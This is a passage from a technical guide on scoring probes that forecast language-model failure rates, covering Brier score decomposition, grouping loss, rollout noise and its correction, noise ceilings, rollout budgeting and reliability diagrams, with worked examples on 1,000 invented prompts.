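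| C | 0.028 | 0.0976 | 0.166 | 0.028 | 30% | 71% | 0.848 |

Each probe's Brier score is 0.138 higher than its error against the true rates, so both columns rank the probes in the same order. The skill percentages differ greatly because the constant forecast's error is 0.2356 against outcomes but only 0.0976 against rates. Probe A's forecasts could not be better, but they remove only 41% of the error against outcomes, which could look mediocre on its own.

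A probe that reads only the prompt can have a resolution of at most Var(q), because it cannot separate prompts by more than their failure rates differ. Its highest possible skill against outcomes is therefore Var(q) divided by UNC, or 41% here. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* uses the same ratio for disease forecasts. The ratio also equals a perfect forecaster's average forecast for people who fall ill minus its average forecast for people who stay well. Probe A's forecasts average 0.64 on failures and 0.22 on passes, and the difference before rounding is also 0.41.

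### Which probe can be repaired

Probes B and C have nearly the same Brier score, but other common measures rank them in opposite orders. B is better on expected calibration error (0, compared with 0.14 for C), but C has the higher AUROC.

Probe C's forecasts are too close to 0.5, and doubling each one and subtracting 0.5 corrects them. Forecasts of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the Brier score drops to 0.138, the same as probe A's. No formula can do this for probe B, because it forecasts 0.25 both for 500 prompts that rarely fail and for 300 that fail half the time, and any rescaling would again give all 800 the same number. Zhu and Ebert give forecasters the general rule that statistical correction can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

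An even simpler correction is to shift all the forecasts by the same amount, which requires only the average failure rate. In *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, Kull and Flach (2015) call the error this removes adjustment loss and prove that the shift never worsens the Brier score if the average is correct. Probe C's average forecast is 0.44, which is 0.06 too high. Lowering every forecast by 0.06 would remove 0.06² = 0.0036 of its reliability term. The remaining 0.0244 comes from forecasts that are too close together, so correcting it requires spreading them out.

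In practice, the evaluator has to learn the correction from a limited sample and can get it wrong. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, recalibrated two credit-risk models, using separate data to fit the correction. The logarithmic score (lower is better) improved from 0.73 to 0.55 for logistic regression but worsened from 0.52 to 0.63 for a random forest. An evaluator who fits the correction to a small set of prompts can therefore expect probe C to gain at most 0.028.

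Averaging probes can improve resolution but make calibration worse. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, two calibrated forecasters each give 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally common. The event never happens when both give 0.25, always happens when both give 0.75, and happens half the time when they differ. Each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.1875. Averaging their forecasts improves the score to 0.156 because it doubles the resolution. But the average is not calibrated, since the event never happens when the average is 0.25. An evaluator who averages probes from several layers should therefore recalibrate the result, even if each probe is calibrated.

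A probe with higher resolution can still be worse for some uses. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that two sets of judgments with equal resolution can support opposite decisions. A fourth probe might forecast 0.1 for the easiest 500 prompts and 0.66 for the rest. It would be calibrated, and its resolution of 0.0784 would be higher than probe B's 0.0676. But an engineer who wants to send a prompt to a stronger model whenever the chance of failure exceeds 0.8 would find all 200 of the hardest prompts with probe B and none with the fourth probe. An engineer who accepts answers unchecked when the chance of failure is below 0.2 would find 500 such prompts with the fourth probe and none with probe B.

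### The highest possible AUROC

Probe A's forecasts exactly match the true failure rates, yet its AUROC is only 0.848. Pairing each of the 380 failures with each of the 620 passes gives 235,600 pairs. The failure has the higher forecast in 175,500 pairs and the same forecast as the pass in 48,600. In the other 11,500, the prompt with the lower failure rate happened to fail while the one with the higher rate passed. Counting ties as half gives 0.848. Ranking prompts by their true failure rates maximizes expected AUROC, so no probe that reads only the prompt can have a higher expected AUROC on this set.

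The highest possible AUROC depends on how the failure rates are spread out. *Risk prediction for individual patients* simulated several distributions of medical risk. The highest AUROC was 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve around the middle, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.93 when most were close to 0 or 1. If every prompt had the same failure rate, the highest possible AUROC would be 0.5.

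An AUROC of 0.80 is therefore close to the best possible on a set with a ceiling of 0.83 but leaves clear room for improvement on one with a ceiling of 0.93. The ceiling can also move when the decoding policy changes. If a larger reasoning budget makes the model pass some prompts almost always and fail others almost always, a probe's AUROC can rise even if the probe extracts no more information from the activations. One attempt per prompt is not enough to determine the ceiling, because a set where every prompt fails 38% of the time can't be distinguished from one where 38% of prompts always fail. A late probe can exceed the ceiling because it can tell apart rollouts of the same prompt.

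### Grouping loss

Probe B is perfectly calibrated but still has an error of 0.03 against the true rates. The error comes from the 800 prompts that all get a forecast of 0.25. Their true rates are 0.1 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.0375, and they make up 80% of the set. Kull and Flach call this error grouping loss, because the forecaster has grouped together cases with different true probabilities. In general,

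Mean of (p − q)² = REL + grouping loss

Grouping loss is therefore Var(q) − RES, the variation in failure rates that the forecasts don't explain. The Brier score against outcomes is the Brier score against failure rates plus the sampling variance, which Kull and Flach call irreducible loss.

Their example has eight cases. A classifier gives a probability of 0.9 to the first four and 0.3 to the others. Two of the first four have a true probability of 1 and the other two have 0.5, so a calibrated forecast for all four would be 0.75. The last four each have a true probability of 0.5. On the modern scale, the classifier's Brier score of 0.25 consists of 0.031 from miscalibration, 0.031 from grouping and 0.1875 from luck. Recalibration can remove only the miscalibration part.

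Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, show why this matters with a medical example. A calibrated test assigns a 60% risk of cancer to each person in a group, and 60% of them have cancer. But everyone in one half of the group could have cancer and only 20% of the other half, in which case 60% would be the wrong risk for every person.

Grouping loss is hard to measure with only one outcome per case, because a single outcome doesn't reveal the case's true probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a way to estimate a lower bound. They grouped cases by the classifier's confidence. Within each group, they used half the data to train a decision tree that split the cases into regions based on the network's internal features. They then compared the regions' success rates on the other half and subtracted the differences that small samples and binning would produce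 on their own. The result is a lower bound because true probabilities can still vary within a region.

They tested 15 image classifiers on paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renderings of familiar objects. Most had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. They found little or none on ordinary photographs like those the classifiers had trained on. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on five topics it had not trained on but showed no sign of it on five that it had. A probe that works well on its training benchmark may therefore start to give the same score to prompts with different failure rates on a new benchmark, even if someone recalibrates it there.

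Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, measured grouping loss in language models' confidence. They asked roughly 10,000 questions each about people's birth dates, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs. They got confidence scores by asking the model to state a probability or by checking whether its repeated answers agreed. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the agreement score looked well calibrated over all the birth-date questions, but calibration was satisfactory for American and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

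They then compared ordinary recalibration with a method that sorts the questions into eight groups and recalibrates each group separately. The table gives their results, halved to match the modern scale, for Mistral's stated probabilities on the composer questions.

| Confidence score | Brier score | Calibration loss (REL) | Estimated grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.642 | 0.473 | 0.048 |
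| After ordinary recalibration | 0.171 | 0.0002 | 0.046 |
| After recalibration by group | 0.133 | 0.0009 | 0.004 |

Ordinary recalibration removed almost all of the miscalibration but left almost all of the grouping loss. In some of Chen and colleagues' other tests, the estimated grouping loss rose, possibly because they recalibrated with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases and can map different scores to the same value. Recalibrating by group had no clear advantage on open-ended questions, so the benefit may be limited to short factual ones.

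Checking calibration within known categories can reveal some of the same problem without estimating grouping loss. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of classification models, one model had an expected calibration error of 0.045 on Portuguese requests overall but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Part of that gap is an artefact, because expected calibration error tends to be too high in small groups.

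Repeated rollouts make the grouping loss much easier to estimate. Perez-Lebel and colleagues mention multiple labels per case as a special setting in which the true probabilities can be estimated, and repeated rollouts provide those labels. An evaluator can estimate each prompt's failure rate, measure the forecasts' error against it and subtract REL. This estimates the whole grouping loss, while single outcomes give only a lower bound. Both targets rank probes in the same order, but only repeated rollouts can show directly how far a calibrated probe is from the best possible forecast.

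### What the probe discards and what the activations lack

Grouping loss can have two causes. The activations may contain information about the failure rate that the probe does not use, or the information may not be there. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado separate these causes by splitting the expected score into four terms. For a failure probe, the terms are:

1. **Miscalibration:** the squared gap between the forecast and the average failure rate of prompts that get that forecast.
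2. **Information the probe discards:** the squared gap between that average and the best forecast anyone could make from the activations.
3. **Information the activations lack:** the squared gap between the best forecast from the activations and the prompt's true failure rate.
4. **Luck:** the average of q(1 − q).

The second and third terms add up to the grouping loss against true rates. The derivation applies the law of total variance at each level of information, from the forecast to the activations to the true rate. The decomposition holds for any proper score, as does Murphy's three-term version. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proved the three-term result and showed that a better-informed forecaster has higher resolution.

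Suppose the best possible forecast from the activations could divide probe B's 800 prompts into two halves, with average failure rates of 0.15 and 0.35. Each half is still a mixture of prompts with rates of 0.1 and 0.5. Probe B forecasts 0.25 for both halves, so it discards 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008. The other 0.022 of its grouping loss is information that the activations lack. Its Brier score is then

0.168 = 0 + 0.008 + 0.022 + 0.138

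Recalibration reduces the first term, and a better probe on the same activations reduces the second. To reduce the third, the evaluator has to read another layer, another token, or several layers or tokens at once. In simulations, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that recalibration removed nearly all the miscalibration and left the grouping loss almost unchanged. Giving the model a second input variable reduced the grouping loss, and rounding its scores increased it.

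The second and third terms are hard to separate on real activations. Two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle the activations identify the prompt and therefore its failure rate, and no information about that rate is missing. But a probe can use only patterns that carry over to prompts it has not seen, and how many it finds depends on its design and the amount of training data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a powerful reference model as a stand-in for the best possible forecast. If a larger probe on the same activations does better on new prompts, the improvement in resolution is a minimum for what the smaller probe discarded. If it does no better, the information may be missing from the activations, or the larger probe may have failed to find it.

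## Estimating failure rates from a limited number of rollouts

An evaluator can run each prompt several times and compare a probe's forecasts with how often the model fails, but a limited number of rollouts gives only an estimate of each prompt's true failure rate. With five rollouts per prompt, the noise in these estimates can be as large as the real difference between a mediocre probe and a perfect one.

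### Binomial noise

Suppose a prompt has a failure rate of 0.5 and an evaluator runs it ten times. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and about one time in three the evaluator sees either three or fewer failures or seven or more. For K independent rollouts, the observed failure frequency equals the failure rate q on average and has variance q(1 − q)/K.

This variance adds to the squared error of every probe that reads only the prompt. If the forecast does not depend on the luck of these particular rollouts,

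Expected (p − q-hat)² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/K

The average of q(1 − q) over the 1,000 invented prompts is 0.138, so the noise is 0.138/K. Even probe A, which forecasts every rate exactly, has an expected error no lower than this.

| Rollouts per prompt | Expected error, probe A | Expected error, probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.0276 | 0.0576 |
| 10 | 0.0138 | 0.0438 |
| 50 | 0.0028 | 0.0328 |
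| Unlimited | 0 | 0.030 |

Probe B's real error is 0.030, all of it from missing resolution. With five rollouts, the perfect probe appears to have nearly that much error. Probe B still scores 0.030 worse than probe A in every row, so the noise doesn't favour either probe. But an evaluator who sees only a score of 0.0276 can't tell whether the forecasts are wrong or the frequencies are noisy. Scores from different numbers of rollouts aren't comparable either, which matters for studies like that of Lugoloobi and colleagues, who used 50 rollouts for some models and 5 for another. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 rollouts per question, which would reduce the noise on the invented prompts to 0.0014.

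### Whether the rate stays the same

The binomial formula assumes that a prompt's failure rate is fixed and that its rollouts are independent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested the first assumption on a public log of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The model had answered 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each in five sessions with the same settings.

If a problem's success rate drifted between sessions, its five session averages would vary more than binomial noise alone would produce. Bay and Yearick found almost no extra variation. The correlation between attempts in the same session, beyond what the problem's own rate explains, was about 0.0007. For a prompt with a failure rate of 0.3, this means the rate typically changes by only about 0.01 between sessions.

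The result covers one small model whose weights did not change. A company can update a hosted model or the software that runs it, and then two sessions may measure different systems. An evaluator can check for this by rerunning some prompts on another day and seeing whether the frequencies differ by more than the formula predicts. Rollouts may also not be independent if the software reuses a random seed or returns a stored answer, in which case ten rollouts may contain only one real attempt.

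### Correcting the squared error

The evaluator can estimate the noise from the same rollouts and subtract it. The obvious estimate, q-hat(1 − q-hat)/K, is too small on average. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the expected value of q-hat² is q² + q(1 − q)/K. Therefore

Expected q-hat(1 − q-hat) = q − q² − q(1 − q)/K = q(1 − q) × (K − 1)/K

Dividing by K − 1 instead of K makes up the shortfall. The corrected error for each prompt is

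(p − q-hat)² − q-hat(1 − q-hat)/(K − 1)

For three failures in ten rollouts and a forecast of 0.25, the corrected squared error is 0.0025 − 0.21/9 = −0.021. A real squared error cannot be negative, so the figure means little for one prompt. Over many prompts, the values that are too low cancel those that are too high. The evaluator should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would push the average up.

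The correction doesn't change the ranking of the probes, but it shows how much error a better probe could still remove. With one rollout per prompt, the formula divides zero by zero, because the noise in an outcome can't be estimated from that outcome alone.

Estimates of the lowest error rate that any yes-or-no forecast of failure could achieve need a different correction. For each prompt, this error rate is the smaller of the failure rate q and 1 − q. Using observed frequencies in place of true failure rates makes the estimate too low on average. With five rollouts, the average estimate is 0.31 instead of 0.5 for a prompt with a failure rate of 0.5, but 0.098 instead of 0.1 for a prompt with a failure rate of 0.1. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved that the bias from K rollouts shrinks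 in proportion to 1/K when the failure rates stay away from one half, but only in proportion to 1/√K in the worst case.

Absolute differences have a similar bias, because noise in either direction makes them larger. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured how much irrelevant text before a question changes a model's success rate, using 20 attempts with the text and 20 without. They also simulated the experiment with both sets of attempts drawn from the questions without the text, so that any change was noise, and subtracted the average simulated change from the observed one.

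### The highest possible correlation

Noise in the frequencies also limits how well any forecast can correlate with them. Let r be Var(q)/UNC, the share of the variance in single outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0.414 for the invented prompts. The frequencies have a variance of Var(q) plus the noise, and a perfect probe's covariance with them is Var(q). Its correlation with the frequencies is therefore

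√(Var(q) / (Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]/K)) = √(rK / (1 + (K − 1)r))

Researchers call this limit a noise ceiling.

| Rollouts per prompt | Highest possible correlation | Probe B's expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The noise shrinks every probe's correlation by the same factor, so dividing a probe's observed correlation by the ceiling gives its correlation with the true rates. For probe B, this is 0.73/0.88 = 0.83. The formula is exact for ordinary correlation in a large set of prompts and approximate for rank correlation.

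Real benchmarks can have values of r similar to the invented one. Bay and Yearick estimated r at 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama 3 models on two mathematics benchmarks, using logs with 10,000 attempts per problem. For r in that range, the ceiling for five rollouts is between 0.88 and 0.94.

The highest correlation a probe can reach with measured failure frequencies depends on the spread of the true rates as well as the number of rollouts. In *VIPBench* (2026), listeners judged whether two recordings came from the same speaker. Pairs of clips cut from a single recording had about 37 judgments each, nearly as many as the most reliable type of pair. Their averages were still unreliable, because almost all of these pairs had similar rates of "same" answers. Similarly, if a model fails about equally often on every prompt in an evaluation, even a perfect probe will correlate weakly with the measured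 frequencies.

### Estimating the ceiling from split halves

An evaluator does not know r in advance but can estimate the ceiling by splitting each prompt's rollouts at random into two halves, computing a failure frequency from each half, and correlating the two sets of frequencies across prompts. With ten rollouts on each invented prompt, the halves have five rollouts each and correlate at 0.78. All ten rollouts together are less noisy than either half, and the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for this:

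Reliability = 2c/(1 + c)

Here c is the correlation between the halves. The reliability is 0.88, and its square root is the ceiling of 0.94.

Reliability is the largest share of the variance that a forecast can explain (R²), and the highest possible correlation is its square root. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that brain researchers often confuse the two. VIPBench gives a reliability of 0.705 and correctly treats it as a limit on R², so the highest possible correlation is √0.705, or about 0.84.

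A forecast can correlate with one half more strongly than the two halves correlate with each other, because both halves have sampling noise and the forecast has none. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a language model's predictions on one measure of ideological differences correlated at 0.47 with half of the human respondents, while the two halves correlated with each other at 0.35.

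Maier and colleagues compared the split-half method with a direct calculation of reliability that needs no random splits. For rollouts, the direct calculation takes the variance of the failure frequencies across prompts, subtracts the average of q-hat(1 − q-hat)/(K − 1), and divides the result by the original variance. In their analysis and simulations, both methods worked well when the underlying signal stayed the same across repeated measurements, but underestimated the ceiling when the signal changed. Both could also overestimate the ceiling when the signal was weak and there were few items, because they replaced negative estimates with zero. Maier and colleagues recommend the direct calculation. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares models with human ratings, used a closely related formula, and the result agreed with its split-half check to within 0.005.

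An evaluator can use the same formulas to calculate how many rollouts to collect. SCRIBE estimated that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when people saw the items out of context and 25 to 29 when they saw them in context. The invented prompts would need 13 rollouts each to reach the same reliability.

A ceiling on correlation can show whether a forecast is weak or its target is unpredictable. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) studied which mathematics problems two small models got better at after further training. Several groups had trained the same starting models in different ways, and Duan compared the gains on problems the models had rarely solved before. For one model, the best predictor available before training was a larger model's success rate, which correlated at 0.52 with the average gain. The ceiling was 0.95, so the predictor captured (0.52/0.95)²,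 or 30%, of the variance that any predictor could explain. The remaining 70% was predictable in principle, since it was consistent across training runs.

### What a second outcome reveals

Probe B forecasts a failure rate of 0.25 for each of 800 prompts, whose actual rates are either 0.1 or 0.5. One rollout per prompt should produce 200 failures on average, the same number as if every rate were 0.25.

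A second rollout on each prompt reveals the difference. A prompt with a failure rate of q fails twice with probability q². If every rate were 0.25, about 50 of the 800 prompts would fail twice. With 500 rates of 0.1 and 300 of 0.5, the expected number is 5 + 75 = 80. In general,

Variance of the rates in a group = share that fail twice − (average failure rate)²

For probe B's group, this gives a grouping loss of 0.1 − 0.0625 = 0.0375. The calculation works because the product of two independent outcomes is 1 only if both fail, so its expected value is q². The corrected squared error relies on the same fact. With two rollouts, it equals (p − y₁)(p − y₂), and with more rollouts it is the average of this product over all pairs.

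Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) applied this idea in *Experts Don't Cheat* by training models to predict two independent answers to the same question, showing them the first answer before they predict the second. A model that already has the right probabilities gains nothing from the first answer, so one that changes its prediction must have been missing information. In probe B's group, one failure raises the chance of a second from 0.25 to 0.40, and multiplying 0.25 by the increase of 0.15 gives 0.0375 again. Johnson and colleagues proved that calibrated predictions of pairs are equivalent to knowing the average and variance of the true probabilities among cases the model can't tell apart. A failure probe trained on pairs of rollouts could therefore report a failure rate and how far the true rate is likely to be from it.

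*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the method from pairs to "k-snapshots", sets of k independent labels for the same case. In the paper's example, a model gives each X-ray in a group a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The scans might all be ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't. One doctor's opinion per scan gives an even split in both situations. With two opinions per scan, doctors disagree about half of the ambiguous scans but never about the clear ones.

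Ahdritz and colleagues call a forecaster kth-order calibrated if it correctly predicts how often each combination of k labels occurs. Two labels are enough to separate luck from ignorance when uncertainty is measured with the function that corresponds to the Brier score, but not to recover the full spread of rates. If 500 of probe B's 800 prompts had a failure rate of 0.4 and the other 300 never failed, we would still expect 200 failures on the first rollout and 80 double failures. A third rollout would start to separate the two cases, with 32 triple failures expected instead of 38.

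Ahdritz and colleagues point out that some outcomes, such as a patient's health, happen only once, so no one can collect a second label for them. A language model can attempt the same prompt again, so an evaluator only has to decide whether a second rollout is worth running.

### More prompts or more rollouts

Suppose an evaluator can afford T rollouts and spends K of them on each of N = T/K prompts, drawn at random from a large pool. Any average over these prompts has two sources of error. S is the variance between prompts and L is the average variance from luck within a prompt, so the law of total variance gives

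Variance of the estimate = S/N + L/(NK) = (K × S + L)/T

Luck contributes L/T however the evaluator divides the budget, but the contribution from differences between prompts grows with K. One rollout per prompt is therefore best when adding prompts uses none of the budget. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar result for language models that grade answers.

To compare probes A and B, the evaluator averages the difference between their squared errors on each rollout:

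(p_A − y)² − (p_B − y)² = p_A² − p_B² − 2(p_A − p_B)y

On each prompt, the randomness of a single rollout's outcome gives the difference between the two probes' squared errors a variance of 4(p_A − p_B)² × q(1 − q). On the invented set, L is 0.0228 and S is only 0.0005, so repeating prompts does little harm.

Measuring how far probe B is from the true rates requires at least two rollouts per prompt. The corrected error has the same S and L here, plus a third term, M/(K − 1), for the uncertainty in the correction. M is twice the average of [q(1 − q)]², or 0.0488. The table shows the standard errors for a budget of 10,000 rollouts.

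| Rollouts per prompt | Prompts | Average failure rate | Brier difference, A and B | Probe B's error against true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0015 | Not possible |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.0015 | 0.0027 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.0017 | 0.0018 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.022 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |

Repeated rollouts reduce the precision of the average failure rate most. Bay and Yearick calculated that, for estimating a benchmark average, 10,000 attempts at one problem are only about as informative as two independent attempts. About 11 rollouts per prompt would be best for estimating a probe's error against the true rates. An evaluator who wants both to compare the probes and to measure how far they are from perfect could use ten rollouts per prompt and lose only about a tenth of the comparison's precision. The loss would be greater on a real benchmark if the gap between the probes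 varied more from prompt to prompt.

Some comparisons require many rollouts no matter how many are run per prompt. The expected Brier scores of probes B and C differ by only 0.002. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the evaluator would need about 24,000 prompts with one rollout each, or 3,850 prompts with ten.

Repeated rollouts also make sense when a new prompt is expensive, perhaps because an expert has to write and check it. If preparing a prompt costs as much as c rollouts, the best number of rollouts per prompt is √(cL/S). With c = 10, the best number is about 21 for comparing probes A and B, but only 4 for estimating the average failure rate.

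An evaluator can also run out of prompts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* includes a factor that reduces the variance between prompts to zero once the evaluator has used the whole benchmark, if the conclusions concern only that benchmark. After that, only repeats can reduce the error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance in a test of general knowledge, so the recommended plan used all 200 questions before adding different wordings of them. A plan that only added questions stopped improving once it had used them all.

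On a fixed set of prompts, the evaluator can also give some prompts more rollouts than others. *Position* (2025) recommends Neyman allocation, a method from survey research that assigns rollouts in proportion to the standard deviation of each prompt's results. The evaluator estimates the standard deviations from a small pilot. For comparing two probes, the relevant standard deviation is 2|p_A − p_B| × √(q(1 − q)), which is zero wherever the forecasts agree. Probes A and B both forecast 0.9 for the 200 hardest prompts, so the evaluator can record a difference of zero there without running the model. Moving those rollouts to the other prompts in the right proportions would cut the variance from luck by 37%. However, a prompt with a failure rate of 0.1 has a 59% chance of passing every rollout in a five-rollout pilot, and the method would then give it no further rollouts.

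### Rare failures and thresholds

A prompt that never fails in ten rollouts may still have a substantial failure rate. If the rate were 26%, ten passes in a row would happen 5% of the time (0.74 to the tenth power), so the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 26%. Fifty passes lower the limit to 6%, and it takes about 300 passes to reach 1%.

Among the 500 invented prompts with a failure rate of 0.1, about 174 would show no failures in ten rollouts, even though Probe A's forecasts for them are exactly right. An evaluator can check very low forecasts by pooling prompts with similar forecasts. If 300 prompts with forecasts near zero get one rollout each and none fails, their average failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence, although a few prompts could have much higher rates.

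Rare successes are just as easy to miss. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) examined a method for finding mathematics problems that a small model could not learn from. The method had set aside 218 problems because, in at least one of five training runs, the model never solved them. When the model later attempted each problem 128 times, it solved 116 of them at least once.

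Chakma and colleagues also measured how reliably a threshold sorts prompts. They listed the problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, then made the list again from new attempts by the same model. They defined agreement as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. From their data, they predicted an agreement of 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem, 0.73 with 16 and 0.88 with 128. An agreement of 0.90 would take about 242 attempts. The noise matters most near the threshold, where one extra success can move a problem off the list. An evaluator who scores a probe on thresholded rates will therefore mislabel many borderline prompts, even with a large number of rollouts.

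Combining several small tests can make this worse. Chakma and colleagues compared one test of 128 rollouts with four tests of 32, keeping a problem only if all four put it below the threshold. Agreement was 0.88 for the single large test and 0.79 for the four small ones. Evaluators should pool the rollouts before they apply a threshold.

### Grader errors

Neither more rollouts nor the binomial correction removes the bias caused by grading errors. If the grader randomly marks 5% of passes as failures and 5% of failures as passes, then as K grows, the observed failure rate converges to 0.14 when the true rate is 0.1, and to 0.86 when the true rate is 0.9. Bay and Yearick therefore assume an accurate grader and treat grading errors as a separate limitation.

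A mistake in the answer key does more damage, because it affects every rollout on the prompt. If 20 of the 500 easiest invented prompts had a wrong key, the apparent failure rate of those 20 would rise from 0.1 to at least 0.9. Probe A's squared error would increase by at least 0.02 × 0.8² = 0.0128, nearly as much as the binomial noise from ten rollouts. Split-half tests cannot detect the mistake, because both halves contain it. Maier and colleagues warn of the same problem in repeated brain recordings, where the standard methods count shared noise as signal.

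Evaluators can look for wrong answer keys by reading the prompts where the probe's forecast and the observed failure frequency differ most. They should also check a random sample, because correcting only the keys that hurt the probe's score would make the probe look better than it is.

### Keeping rollouts separate

All of these corrections require that the forecasts not depend on chance variation in the rollouts used for scoring. Suppose a forecaster memorises each prompt's failure frequency from ten rollouts. Its squared error against those same rollouts is 0, which is better than the 0.0138 expected from a perfect probe. Against ten new rollouts, its expected error is 0.0276, or 0.0138 after the correction. Applying the correction to the error of 0 would give an average of about −0.0138. A clearly negative average over many prompts suggests that the same rollouts were used both to make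 the forecasts and to score them.

The evaluator needs new prompts, not just new rollouts of the prompts used to train the probe. The same applies to prompts used in any later step that learns from outcomes, such as choosing a layer or recalibrating the forecasts.

The overlap can also be less obvious. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model's uncertainty about a question predicted how much irrelevant text would change its success rate. They calculated both quantities partly from the same attempts at the plain question and got a rank correlation as high as 0.66. With separate attempts for each, the correlation was 0.21.

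Duan found a smaller effect in the noise ceilings. Each training run's gain was its success rate minus the starting model's, and every run used the same estimate of the starting model's rate. If that estimate was too low on a problem by chance, all the runs seemed to have improved on it. Using separate estimates for the two sides of each comparison lowered the ceilings from 0.89 to 0.80 for one starting model and from 0.90 to 0.84 for the other.

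## Drawing and reading reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots how often the model failed against the probability of failure that the probe forecast. It shows which forecasts are too high and which are too low, whereas REL and ECE reduce all the errors to one number. To draw one, an evaluator takes these steps:

1. Sort the prompts by forecast.
2. Divide them into bins of similar forecasts.
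3. Calculate each bin's average forecast and its observed failure frequency.
4. Plot one point per bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the failure frequency on the vertical axis.
5. Add the diagonal, where the two are equal, and a bar chart of the number of prompts in each bin.

Some diagrams place each point at the middle of its bin instead of at the average forecast, which can make a calibrated probe look miscalibrated. If most forecasts between 0 and 0.1 are close to 0.01 and the failure frequency is 0.01, the probe is calibrated in that bin, but the point would appear at 0.05 on the horizontal axis and fall below the diagonal.

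On the 1,000 invented prompts, probe C's forecasts of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give points at heights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The line through them is steeper than the diagonal because the forecasts are too close to 0.5. Forecasts that are too extreme give a line flatter than the diagonal. If every point lies above the diagonal, the probe underestimates the failure rate at every forecast. Rotating a diagram of success probabilities by 180 degrees converts it into a diagram of failure probabilities.

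Probes A and B have all their points on the diagonal. So does a forecaster who always states the average, with a single point at 0.38. REL is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and RES is the average squared vertical distance from the points to a horizontal line at 0.38. Both averages weight each point by its number of prompts. The bar chart matters because a point far from the diagonal may represent only four prompts.

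### Bins and isotonic curves

Most probes give nearly every prompt a different forecast, so the evaluator has to choose the bins. Equal-width bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, are easy to read, but some may hold very few prompts. Equal-count bins avoid this but can be very wide where forecasts are sparse. For example, if nine prompts in ten get a forecast below 0.1, nine of ten equal-count bins lie below 0.1 and the last covers the rest of the range.

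Errors within a wide bin can cancel out. Suppose half the prompts in a bin have a forecast of 0.42 and fail 58% of the time, while the other half have a forecast of 0.58 and fail 42% of the time. The average forecast and the failure frequency are both 0.5, so the point lies on the diagonal. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this cancellation as one of two errors in binned calibration measures. The other is sampling noise, which gets worse as the bins get narrower.

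In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) found that changing from 9 to 10 or 11 equal-width bins drastically changed the diagram for one set of 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Equal-count bins can also be unstable, typically because several identical forecasts fall at the edge of a bin. Repeated rollouts of the same prompt create many such ties. An evaluator should therefore assign whole prompts to bins, because assigning rollouts individually could split a prompt's ten rollouts between two bins.

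Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which chooses the bins from the data, assuming that the failure rate never falls as the forecast rises. It sorts the prompts by forecast and starts with each prompt's own outcome. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two and gives both their average, repeating this until the values never decrease. For example, five prompts with forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 might have outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are out of order, so both become 0.5, and the curve runs 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

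Each flat stretch of the curve is a bin, and its height is the failure frequency in that bin. For the European weather centre's rain forecasts in Niamey, one bin covered forecasts from 0.17 to 0.38, and it rained after 12.5% of them. Another covered forecasts from 0.40 to 0.81, and it rained after 48.1% of them. The method did not detect that forecasts within either range separated wetter days from drier ones.

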